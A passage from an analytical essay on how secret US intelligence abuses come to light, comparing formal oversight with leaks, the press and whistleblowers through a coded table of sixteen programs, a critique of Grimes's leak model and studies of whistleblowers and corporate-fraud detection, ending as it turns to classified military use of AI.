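The problem continued after 2013. POGO describes later testimony about an analyst who looked up two people from an online dating service, and about two analysts who checked on a prospective tenant. POGO also sued to obtain a 2021 inspector general's report on searches in early 2019. An analyst reported one of the two breaches it highlights, and an auditor found the other.

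### Broken rules and accepted policies

In all these cases auditors or judges could compare what employees did with a written rule. That comparison misses abuses in programs that ran without court approval. Before May 2006 the surveillance court had not approved the telephone-records program or set any rules for it, so the NSA had no court rules to break. The warrantless wiretapping that the *New York Times* revealed in 2005 also ran without the court's approval, though its presiding judge knew of it. The Drug Enforcement Administration never brought its bulk collection of call records to a judge.

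After the court approved the NSA's collection, audits checked whether the agency followed the court's rules, not whether the collection was lawful. Walton objected that analysts were comparing records with about 16,000 unapproved numbers, but he did not stop the NSA from collecting nearly everyone's records, a practice another court later found unlawful. An auditor could have certified perfect compliance with Walton's rules while this larger abuse continued.

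The court sometimes rejects a policy before it starts. In February 2025 it found that proposed search and disclosure rules for surveillance of the international drug trade were unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, partly because they did too little to prevent the surveillance from being used for ordinary crime control. But the court seldom reopens a basic question it has settled. In March 2025, citing its earlier decisions, it again declined to require a separate constitutional justification for each search for an American. A trial judge in New York had recently taken a different view in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, which the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses. As a defendant, Hasbajrami had a lawyer to argue for him, which nobody has in the surveillance court, although outside advisers now help its judges.

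The system also relies heavily on the agencies to report their own violations. The court has no inspectors, and the Justice Department's auditors mostly work from logs that agency staff create. Notices can arrive late. After the NSA moved to a new reporting system in August 2024, it filed 889 late notifications in three months, compared with 63 in the previous three. An earlier inspector general's report, summarised by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2022), found that poor communication between the FBI and the National Security Division had substantially delayed reports of violations to the court.

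The FBI's internal audit office, which Attorney General William Barr authorised in 2020, has never filled all its posts. In 2025 the FBI abolished the senior position that led it. The legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to expire by April 2026.

### How long the rulings stayed secret

The court and some members of Congress usually learned of these violations well before the public did.

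| Finding | Court's ruling | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list | March 2009 | September 2013 | 4½ years |
| Domestic messages in upstream collection | October 2011 | August 2013 | 22 months |
| Improper FBI searches | October 2018 | October 2019 | 12 months |
| FBI filter function | March 2025 | September 2025 | 6 months |
| Similar tools at several agencies | March 2026 | Still secret in late November 2026 | More than 8 months |

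Officials released the 2009 and 2011 rulings only after Snowden's disclosures had made the programs publicly controversial. Later delays were shorter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) published the March 2025 opinion on 12 September, two days before the 180-day limit.

The 2026 ruling has reversed that progress. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for its release within 15 days, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office. The administration refused. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) described the ruling as evidence of "serious abuses", but he had to put the details in a classified letter for senators to read in a secure office. He had faced the same limit in 2011 over the telephone-records program.

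Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the legal deadline for declassifying the surveillance court's opinion passed in mid-September. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. Because Section 702 lapsed in June, the surveillance now depends on the March ruling. Congress is deciding whether to revive the law while the public still cannot read what the court found.

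## Who was first: a count across the cases

The sixteen secret programs below are listed by date to show how often formal oversight came first. The answer depends heavily on what counts as knowing, publishing or forcing a change, so the counting rules come before the numbers.

### Coding rules

- **Programs.** A program counts if it was an abuse in the sense used throughout this history. Each has its own row, even where one scandal exposed several. The break-in at the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist is out because White House aides organised it. The CIA's mail opening and drug experiments are out because it is unclear which outsider first recognised them as wrong. Violations within programs that the surveillance court supervised come in only later, as a test.
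- **First detection.** The chain of command covers the people who took part in a program, their superiors and the lawyers who advised them. Anyone else can be first, including a colleague in the same agency, but must have seen a possible wrong and not merely heard of the program.
- **First publication.** This is the earliest account specific enough for readers to understand what the agency was doing, even if officials denied it.
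- **Exposure lag.** Lags are in whole years, and several start dates are approximate.
- **Formal oversight.** The temporary inquiries of 1975 count. Ordinary courts and prosecutors do not, because they act only when a case comes up.

| Program | Start | First detection | First publication | Official confirmation | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK telegram copying | August 1945 | May 1975, Church Committee staff | July 1975, New York *Daily News* | November 1975 | 30 |
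| CIA funding of the student association | Early 1950s | March 1966, Michael Wood | February 1967, *Ramparts* | February 1967 | About 15 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | March 1971, burglars | December 1973, NBC News | December 1973 | 17 |
| FBI burglaries of the Socialist Workers Party | 1958 | July 1973, the party | 1976, the party's lawsuit | 1976 | 18 |
| Army surveillance of civilians | 1965 | 1968, Christopher Pyle | January 1970, *Washington Monthly* | 1970 | 5 |
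| CIA spying on the anti-war movement | 1967 | Late 1960s, junior CIA staff | December 1974, *New York Times* | January 1975 | 7 |
| NSA watch list of protesters (MINARET) | October 1967 | August 1973, Justice Department prosecutors | October 1975, Church Committee | October 1975 | 8 |
| NSA watch list of drug suspects | 1970 | 1975, official inquiries | October 1975, Church Committee | October 1975 | 5 |
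| FBI investigation of CISPES | 1981 | Unclear | By February 1987, an FBI informant | January 1988 | 6 |
| Contra supply network | 1984 | 1985, newspapers | 1985, newspapers | November 1986 | 1 |
| Arms sales to Iran | 1985 | November 1986, *Ash-Shiraa* | November 1986, *Ash-Shiraa* | November 1986 | 1 |
| DEA telephone database | 1992 | 2014–15, a defendant's lawyers | January 2015, a court filing | January 2015 | 23 |
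| NSA wiretapping without warrants | October 2001 | By July 2003, a senator and a judge | December 2005, *New York Times* | December 2005 | 4 |
| NSA bulk telephone records | October 2001 | May 2006, *USA Today* | May 2006, *USA Today* | June 2013 | 5 |
| CIA detention and interrogation | 2002 | November 2002, CIA inspector general | December 2002, *Washington Post* | September 2006 | Under 1 |
| FBI exigent letters | 2003 | 2006–07, Justice Department inspector general | March 2007, the same inspector general | March 2007 | 4 |

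### Two hard cases

There are at least five candidates for who first detected SHAMROCK. Two committee chairmen heard in 1948 that the arrangement was legally doubtful, but perhaps only as it applied to foreign governments' messages. Representative Lucien Nedzi read the Family Jewels file in 1973, presumably including its mention of the New York office where the NSA copied telegrams, but nothing suggests that he noticed it.

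CIA lawyers probably noticed the problem. In *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider writes that Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, told him the CIA stopped providing the office in 1973 because its lawyers had raised concerns. But the lawyers were advising a participant, so under the rules they count as inside the chain of command. The Rockefeller Commission may have heard about the office in March 1975, but it was investigating only the CIA.

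The remaining candidate is the Church Committee's staff. *Time of Investigations Part 1*, an NSA history from the Department of Defense, also says that they found SHAMROCK in a document search. It says the discovery led the committee to extend its inquiry to the NSA, but Snider remembers being assigned to investigate the NSA months earlier. The committee gets the credit in this row under either account, but a slightly different rule about lawyers would give it to the CIA and change the date to 1973.

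First publication is easier to date, though people often credit the wrong body. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSA Surveillance and the Failure of Intelligence Oversight* (2013) credits the Church Committee's investigation with first revealing SHAMROCK and the two watch lists to the public. But the *Daily News* reported on SHAMROCK more than three months before Church's public report. If Snider is right that the leak probably came from the committee's own staff, the newspapers were first to publish something the committee had found.

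The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, and the press learned of possible abuse in the agency's prisons within weeks of each other. Helgerson learned in November 2002 that a prisoner had died, the *Post* described harsh methods at secret sites in December, and Helgerson opened his review in January. He counts as first because a death in custody is reason enough to suspect wrongdoing. If detection required a formal inquiry, the *Post* would be first. Congressional leaders had received briefings that autumn, but they disagree about what they heard, so the briefings don't establish whether they knew before Helgerson.

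The lag is also debatable. The *Post*'s 2002 article was specific enough to satisfy the publication rule, which gives a lag of under a year. Many readers would instead date public knowledge to Dana Priest's November 2005 article on the prison network, which gives a lag of about three years.

### Counting three times

Formal oversight detected the abuse first in five of the sixteen cases: SHAMROCK, the drug watch list, the warrantless wiretapping, the CIA's prisons and the exigent letters.

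This number depends more on the definition used than the other two do. If an overseer needs only to have known something before the public did, the anti-war program and MINARET also count, bringing the total to seven. Representative Wright Patman's discovery in 1964 that foundations were passing on CIA money is arguably an eighth. But if overseers must have found the abuse through their own search, without a tip, a briefing or another agency's file, only the exigent letters count.

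Presidents have reason to prefer the looser standard. The political scientist Glenn Hastedt notes in E-International Relations that George W. Bush defended the wiretapping partly by saying he had briefed congressional leaders more than 12 times. Barack Obama said in 2013 that Congress had received 35 briefings on the telephone records. The number of briefings is a poor guide to whether members understood the programs or could do anything about them.

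Formal oversight bodies were the first to tell the public in three cases: the two NSA watch lists and the exigent letters. News organisations were first in ten, although NBC needed a lawsuit and Pyle wrote the Army story himself. The other three came out through two court cases and an informant. MINARET could arguably also count as a press disclosure, because the *New York Times* had reported in August 1975 that the NSA was eavesdropping on Americans' international messages. But the article seems to have been too general to reveal the watch list, which the NSA's director described to the committee that October.

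**First to force a change.** The exigent letters are the only clear success. SHAMROCK is probably a second, because the NSA closed it during two inquiries and cited the risk of exposure as one reason.

Publicity prompted the change in nine cases, counting the DEA's database, which closed after disclosures about the NSA. MINARET ended because of criminal trials. The CIA's anti-war program and the drug watch list ended mainly because of doubts within the agencies. No single cause explains the end of the CIA's prisons. The FBI stopped burgling the Socialist Workers Party's New York offices years before anyone could prove the burglaries had happened.

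Some of these changes were less complete than they looked. According to *Timeline of Intelligence Scandals*, by Ibrahimsadeh, Hussain and colleagues, the Army was supposed to destroy its computer files on civilians, but NBC reported in 1975 that the Army had sent copies to the NSA.

Formal oversight came first in five, three or two cases, depending on which version of the claim is tested. It is fair to say that overseers were rarely the first to tell the public or to force a change. But "rarely" is too strong for knowing about the abuses, since overseers had at least some information before the public in nearly half the cases.

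### How long exposure took

The median exposure lag is five and a half years. The lags range from a few months for the CIA's prisons to 30 years for SHAMROCK, and five of the sixteen programs stayed hidden for about 15 years or more.

Measuring to official confirmation raises the median lag to about seven years. The lag grows most for the telephone records program, from five years to almost twelve.

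At least seven of the programs had ended before the public heard of them. Publication still led to new laws or let victims sue, but it came too late to protect anyone while the programs were running.

### Cases missing from the table

The table can include only programs that someone eventually exposed, so it omits any abuses that overseers found and ended in secret. Adding seven such cases would give formal oversight a majority on who knew first (12 of 23), and adding thirteen would give it a majority on who forced a change (15 of 29). Adding them would not raise its count on who told the public, because those cases stayed secret.

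Nobody outside the government can say whether seven such cases exist. The programs that ended before publication offer a clue, because they ended quietly and later came to light. Overseers probably helped end only one of them, SHAMROCK. In most of the others, officials acted because they feared a trial or a newspaper story, or because their own lawyers and staff objected. If the endings that remain secret are similar, agencies corrected themselves in many of them and overseers played little part, but seven cases are weak evidence for that.

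Abuses that nobody caught are missing too, so the true lags are probably longer than the table suggests.

The list of sixteen programs here probably overstates the role of the press, because historians and reporters write most about abuses that caused an uproar. The *Timeline of Intelligence Scandals*, which covers France, Germany, Britain and the United States, has a stronger form of the same bias. It records a "starting point" for each case, and eight of its nine earliest cases, from 1957 to 1983, reached the public through news reports. The other began with a press conference that two NSA defectors held in Moscow. But a catalogue of scandals can hardly include an abuse that an inspector general fixed without publicity.

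The count also depends on how the cases are divided. If the three NSA programs of the 1970s were counted as one case, formal oversight would have been first to publish only once, because newspapers reported on SHAMROCK before the committee described either watch list.

### If routine violations count

The table leaves out violations that government lawyers reported to the surveillance court. This is the most questionable coding rule, because the court found in 2011 and 2018 that agencies had broken the law and the Constitution, which meets the definition of an abuse. Adding the four published rulings of 2009, 2011, 2018 and 2025 as separate cases changes the results considerably.

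| Formal oversight came first in | Sixteen programs | With four court rulings added |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 5 of 16 (31%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Telling the public | 3 of 16 (19%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Forcing a change | 2 of 16 (13%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

In these figures, formal oversight gets credit for everything that government lawyers reported to the court and officials later released. That is generous to oversight, since officials released the 2009 and 2011 rulings only after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

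Counting individual violations would make the table meaningless. Hastedt mentions 2013 disclosures that the NSA had recorded 2,776 violations in one year. The agency called the number minuscule and blamed unintentional errors. These violations would outnumber the sixteen programs by more than 170 to one, and the result would depend almost entirely on who had found them. A mistyped telephone number and 30 years of copied telegrams should not count equally. It seems more sensible to conclude that internal checks find most breaches of existing rules, while outsiders, and insiders who speak out, have more often exposed programs whose basic purpose or method was wrong.

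### Before and after the reforms of the 1970s

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress generally trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves until the permanent committees began work in 1976 and 1977. Eight of the sixteen programs began before then and eight afterwards. The median lag was eleven and a half years for the earlier programs and four years for the later ones.

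Part of that fall appears only because recent programs with long lags have not been exposed yet and so are missing from the count. A program that began in 2002 and stays hidden for 30 years will not enter any table until 2032. In a fairer comparison, using only programs exposed within ten years of starting, the median fell from six years to four. That is a modest improvement, and it could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

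Who came first changed even less. Formal oversight was first to know in two of the earlier cases and three of the later ones. It was first to publish in two of the earlier cases and one of the later ones. The reforms did change what overseers already knew when a story broke. After the 1974 story on CIA spying, Congress could respond by creating intelligence committees and a surveillance court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hundreds of Classified Leaks Under Review by IC Inspector General* points out that this remedy was unavailable in 2013 because those bodies already existed. They had known about the telephone records program for years.

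*Investigations Done Right and Wrong* (Light 2013) covers a similar period for the whole federal government. It classes the 100 most significant investigations by Congress and presidents between 1945 and 2012 according to whether a fire alarm or a police patrol set them off. Fire alarms set off 20 of the 42 investigations that began before President Nixon resigned in 1974 and 35 of the 58 that began afterwards, a rise from 48 to 60 per cent. The number set off by police patrols barely changed.

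Light offers two explanations and suspects both are true: government failures have become more frequent, and members of Congress have spent less effort looking for them. His analysis also suggests that investigators have more freedom in routine oversight but get more public attention when they respond to an urgent event.

Light's figures show what started an investigation, not who first discovered the problem, and few of the 100 investigations concern intelligence. In *Introducing the Search for Answers* (Brookings, 2013), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, Light acknowledges "many subjective judgments" about which investigations were significant. He also combined related inquiries, so 64 of his 100 cases involve more than one investigating body. Even with those limits, his tally gives no sign that the 1970s reforms made Congress as a whole more likely to discover problems itself.

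### Does it matter who was first?

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who worked in the Defense and Justice Departments under George W. Bush, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that presidents gained extraordinary powers after September 2001 but also became more accountable than ever before. The press, the courts, inspectors general, Congress and advocacy groups all watched the executive branch, and each produced material the others could use. If they form a single system, asking who was first in the later cases gives one participant the credit for a joint result.

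Goldsmith's essay *Obama*, based on the book, explains how the parts connect. Reporters published secrets, which often spurred Congress to act. Judges ruled against the president, which left him without legal authority and forced him to ask Congress for it. Advocacy groups sued for documents and passed what they learned to reporters and legislators. Government lawyers and inspectors general enforced laws, many of them from the 1970s. Goldsmith thinks Obama kept so many of Bush's counterterrorism policies mainly because, by 2009, this process had led the other branches to examine, alter and approve most of them.

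He does not claim that the participants cooperated willingly. *Power and Constraint* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, quotes his phrase "a harmonious system of mutual frustration" and notes that everyone he interviewed believed their own side was losing.

The history of SHAMROCK supports him, although the program ended long before the period he studied. Disclosures at Ellsberg's trial led the CIA to compile the Family Jewels. That file helped Seymour Hersh write his story, which led the Senate to create the Church Committee, and the committee found SHAMROCK in the file. The trial, the internal review, the newspaper and the Senate inquiry each did something the others could not, so calling the committee "first" leaves out most of how SHAMROCK came to light.

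In a smaller case, in February 2013, someone leaked a Justice Department paper on the legal case for killing American citizens who had joined al-Qaeda abroad. Within days the administration gave the congressional intelligence committees two secret legal opinions it had been withholding. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the leak had made this disclosure possible, and said this should prompt some soul-searching on a committee that had relentlessly criticised leaks.

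The weakness in Goldsmith's argument is that most members of such a system do not know there is anything to respond to until somebody alerts them. Senator Jay Rockefeller and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly both had concerns about the warrantless wiretapping by 2003, but advocacy groups could not sue over it and most members of Congress could not debate it until the *Times* published its story more than two years later. The exposure lag, which has a median of more than five years, is a rough measure of how long most of the system is unable to respond.

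Goldsmith could reply that the alarm need not be public. He cites a CIA investigator, evidently Helgerson, who discovered abuses in the interrogation program and helped change them "long before public knowledge of the abuses". Helgerson did learn details that the public would not read for years. But the *Post* had reported the harsh methods before his review began, and the suspension that followed his report lasted only weeks. When an alarm reaches only the agency's leaders, they are free to decide how much to change.

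A stronger point for Goldsmith is that a public alarm often fails too. *USA Today* described the telephone records program in 2006, and the program continued for another nine years. Reporting it first accomplished little until Snowden supplied a document that courts and legislators could use. Asking who was first is therefore more useful for finding where exposure failed than for ranking the channels by merit.

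*An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a critical review of the book, accuses Goldsmith of discounting the harm that the government's excesses did to people. The lags partly support that criticism, since a correction that arrives after five years does not help those mistreated in the meantime. Goldsmith accepts that the system has drawbacks, including harmful leaks and slower decisions, and says it is hard to know whether its benefits outweigh them.

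His description also dates from 2012, and several of the internal watchdogs he relied on have since become weaker. *White House Inspection* (2026) notes that, besides the inspectors general, the heads of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, and the Office of Government Ethics have lost their posts. In three of the five cases where formal oversight was first to know, an inspector general or officials whom the executive branch had to inform in secret detected the abuse. If inspectors general become less willing to investigate, or the executive branch shares less with those officials, leakers, reporters and people who sue will have to raise more of the first alarms.

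## What statistics on leaks and whistleblowers add

The sixteen programs show who spoke up, but not how many people knew and said nothing. Researchers have approached this question with a mathematical model of leaks, case studies of whistleblowers, and counts of who detects corporate fraud. Like the sixteen programs, these studies all leave out secrets that nobody exposed.

### The chance that one insider talks

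The physicist David Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), built a model to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked Moon landing would soon come out. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If N people know, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does not is therefore:

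φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the average number of leaks per year. If leaks come at random and at a steady rate, like cars arriving at a traffic light, the chance of at least one leak in t years is:

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

Here exp is the exponential function, and exp(−φt) is the chance of no leak in that time. When pN is small, φ is approximately pN, and the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−pNt).

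Grimes estimated p from three secrets that employees had exposed. Snowden revealed PRISM, the NSA's collection of messages from internet companies, in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors observed black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment from them. Examiners at the FBI's crime laboratory used unsound forensic methods until a colleague, Frederic Whitehurst, exposed them. Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50 per cent chance of being exposed by the time it came out.

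| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p (per person per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest value of p, about four in a million. If 1,000 people know about a secret program for five years, p × 1,000 × 5 is 0.02, and the chance of a leak is 1 − exp(−0.02), or about 2 per cent. With 30,000 people, the product is 0.61 and the chance is about 46 per cent, though Grimes's full formula gives 44 per cent. He calculated that to keep the risk below 5 per cent, conspirators could let in about 2,500 people for a five-year secret, but only 125 for one lasting a century.

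The estimated risk depends heavily on the value chosen for p. With the value from the FBI laboratory, it is 71 per cent for 1,000 people over five years.

### Problems with the estimate

Three days after PLOS ONE published the paper, a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out a mistake in the formula (*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, 2016). For secrets whose keepers gradually die, Grimes's curve rose and then fell, as if a leaked secret could become secret again. Grimes accepted the point. He corrected the formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), but he reused the old value of p and added no new cases. The mistake does not affect the worked example, because the number of insiders there stays the same.

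The formula for a fixed number of insiders has a smaller flaw. It uses φ, a probability, as the yearly rate of leaks, so the rate can never exceed one, and no group, however large, could reach a 95 per cent risk of a leak in less than three years. For the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, Grimes gets 3.7 years, while the simplified formula, which has no such ceiling, gives 1.8.

The values Grimes put into the formula are a bigger problem. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate were the NSA's entire staff, and he knew that far fewer were likely to have known about the program. He chose the large number because it makes p small, which favours the conspirators. That is sensible when trying to show that a hoax would fail, but it doesn't help in judging how safe a real secret is. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times larger, and the five-year risk for 1,000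 insiders would be 87 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the fullest published criticism of the model. He argues that an institution's size is almost no guide to how many of its staff could discover a particular secret. Hagen also disputes Grimes's choice of 1947 as the starting date for Tuskegee. Doctors were then withholding penicillin that would have cured the men, but they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers that estimate of p to about 2.6 in a million.

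Using only exposed secrets pushes the estimate of p in the opposite direction. Imagine 100 programs, each known to 30,000 people. Ten leak after about six years and the other 90 never do. A researcher who saw only the ten and used Grimes's method would conclude that such a program has a 50 per cent chance of leaking within six years. The true figure is 10 per cent, and the true p is about a seventh of the estimate. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other assumptions more than offset it. He may be right, but three exposed cases are not enough to tell, because the size of the bias depends on how many secrets are still hidden.

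The assumption that one leak is enough is also doubtful. Hagen points out that several people had described parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that his company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, alerted Congress, then went to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him. Neither had the documents that made Snowden so hard to dismiss. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial condemning the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it. These attempts should count toward p, and raise it, if p measures how often insiders talk. Counting only successful attempts would make p depend on editors and officials as well as on insiders.

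The model also treats insiders as identical and independent. A systems administrator who can copy thousands of files threatens a secret much more than a clerk who knows only a code name. Insiders also influence one another. Christopher Pyle's first article on Army surveillance, for example, encouraged former agents to come forward, while a prosecution like Drake's may discourage others. And when hundreds of employees trust the same legal opinion, their decisions to stay silent are strongly correlated.

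Suppose that insiders in half of all programs are twice as likely to talk as Grimes estimated, while those in the other half never talk. The average p is unchanged, but the chance that a program with 30,000 insiders leaks within five years, averaged across both kinds, falls from 46 per cent to 35.

A secret does become harder to keep as more people learn it and more time passes, as the model assumes. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that this argument cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. The model also covers only leaks from inside, so it would have missed the Media burglary. Its figure of 2 per cent for 1,000 insiders could be far too low or several times too high, so it is too uncertain to plan around.

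### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Beri and Baker studied why whistleblowers decided to report. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each, reading interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases, and three cases involved the NSA.

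At least 26 of the 30 people acted partly for moral reasons, at least ten had a grudge, and eight had some prospect of money. Whistleblowers have an interest in appearing principled, so Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite work by Kesselheim and colleagues on people who had sued drug companies under a law that pays whistleblowers. Those people also ranked integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although they stood to gain a great deal of money.

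The most common deterrents were social pressure (at least 14 cases), fear of retaliation (13) and doubt that anybody would act on the report (12). The sources often didn't mention deterrents, so the true numbers could be much higher.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half first reported it inside their organisation and half outside, but at least 25 of the 30 made their last report to an outsider. This fits a pattern in which people try internal channels, get nowhere and then look elsewhere. It also reflects how the lists were compiled, since an employee whose manager fixes the problem promptly is unlikely to become famous. With only 30 cases, the figure of one half would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, even if the whistleblowers were a random sample.

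Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure is the share if none of the unclear cases involved retaliation, and the higher figure is the share if all of them did. Between 20 and 30 per cent unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half, though it helped at least five.

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. They included Thomas Tamm, a source for the *New York Times* story on warrantless wiretapping; Chelsea Manning, who gave Army and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks; and Reality Winner, who sent an NSA document to The Intercept. Investigators identified Manning and Winner, and both went to prison.

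Beri and Baker think more whistleblowers want anonymity than these figures suggest, because unnamed people rarely end up on lists of notable people. A tally by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, suggests they are right. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous cases selected from the year to February 2026, more than all the named cases the group had documented in nearly a decade.

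The study's most serious gap concerns colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet. Beri and Baker collected some information about colleagues but found it too sparse to publish. If many of those who kept quiet also had strong moral objections, such objections do not explain why one person reported and the others didn't. The case studies are therefore better evidence of what happens to whistleblowers than of why people report wrongdoing.

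### Who detects corporate fraud

Studies of corporate fraud have larger samples, and they compare employees and reporters directly with official checkers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with shareholder lawsuits filed against American companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases. Most of the frauds were only alleged, because the companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud, and coded every case again a year later.

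In 64 cases the company revealed the problem itself, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152. The shares below are for the main groups.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
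| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The auditors, who check company accounts, and the SEC, which polices the securities markets, together found fewer than one case in five. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent and the auditors' fell to 7 per cent.

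These numbers, like the count of sixteen programs, depend on coding rules. Dyck and colleagues credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not to Sherron Watkins, the executive most people remember as the whistleblower, because the scandal was already under way when her warnings became public. They credited the media only when a story did not attribute its information to anyone, even an unnamed employee. By that rule, the *New York Times* story on warrantless wiretapping, which relied on officials' accounts, would count as a disclosure by employees. Some of the credit the press receives for exposing intelligence abuses therefore belongs to the people who talked to reporters.

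Money seems to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds and 14 per cent of those in other industries. The gap is statistically significant but, judging by the percentages, depends on only about seven employees. Three whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

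Most employees gained nothing like this. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15 per cent of those who missed a fraud that somebody else exposed. But journalists who exposed a fraud were somewhat more likely to be promoted than colleagues in similar jobs.

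Auditors and the SEC detected a larger share of frauds after the Enron scandal, when a new standard made auditors more responsible for looking for fraud. The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent, and the SEC's from 5 to 10. The new standard may not explain the whole increase, because the period after the change was short and the collapse of Enron's accounting firm had also frightened auditors.

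*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives more recent figures. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so their tips revealed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers and suppliers provided most of the other tips. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

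Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in all 14 editions of the ACFE report since 1996. But ACFE members submit cases voluntarily, and every case had already reached a professional investigator. ACFE cautions that the data do not represent all fraud.

### What carries over to secret agencies

The corporate study's finding most likely to carry over is that detection depends on access. Some of the successful groups, such as employees, came across evidence during their ordinary work. Industry regulators found securities fraud while examining something else. Justice Department prosecutors similarly discovered the NSA's watch list while preparing an answer for a court. People who had to search from outside were at a disadvantage, as Snider was when investigating the NSA before he saw the Family Jewels.

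Auditors' weak record also has a parallel at the NSA, where Congress's auditors worked for years without discovering SHAMROCK. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who explained that an audit relies on "information that the company itself provides". The improvement after Enron suggests that overseers find more wrongdoing when somebody makes them responsible for finding it. Glenn Fine's review of national security letters, which Congress had ordered, fits that pattern.

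Other ways of detecting corporate fraud have no equivalent in intelligence. Short sellers, analysts and shareholders detected nearly a third of the frauds in the 152 cases, which they could do because companies publish accounts and their shares trade publicly. Customers and suppliers can often spot a problem with a bill, but the people whose telegrams the NSA copied saw no sign of the copying.

The ACFE figures need particular care because they concern people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know, so a tip to a manager has a good chance of working. The director of the FBI ran COINTELPRO, so an agent who reported it up the chain of command would have been informing the person responsible. Senior managers often committed or tolerated the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues, which makes those frauds a closer match to COINTELPRO.

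Rewards do not transfer easily either, because they are a share of the money recovered, and when the wrongdoing is unlawful surveillance there is none to recover. The risks are also greater, since an intelligence employee who hands over classified documents may go to prison, while a corporate employee who calls a reporter may lose a career. Inspectors general and the congressional committees offer lawful routes, but at least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. Compartmentation also makes it harder to stay anonymous, because investigators may have only a few possible sources to consider.

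A secret agency has no short sellers or customers to expose its abuses, so employees may account for a larger share of exposures than the 17 per cent in the corporate study. But if the threat of prison keeps most employees quiet, fewer abuses will come out. Employees could therefore expose nearly every abuse that the public learns about while most abuses stay hidden.

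## Which channels would work in a classified AI effort

The US military already runs commercial AI models on its classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models. Early in 2026 it tried to extend these deals across its classified networks, but its talks with Anthropic broke down.

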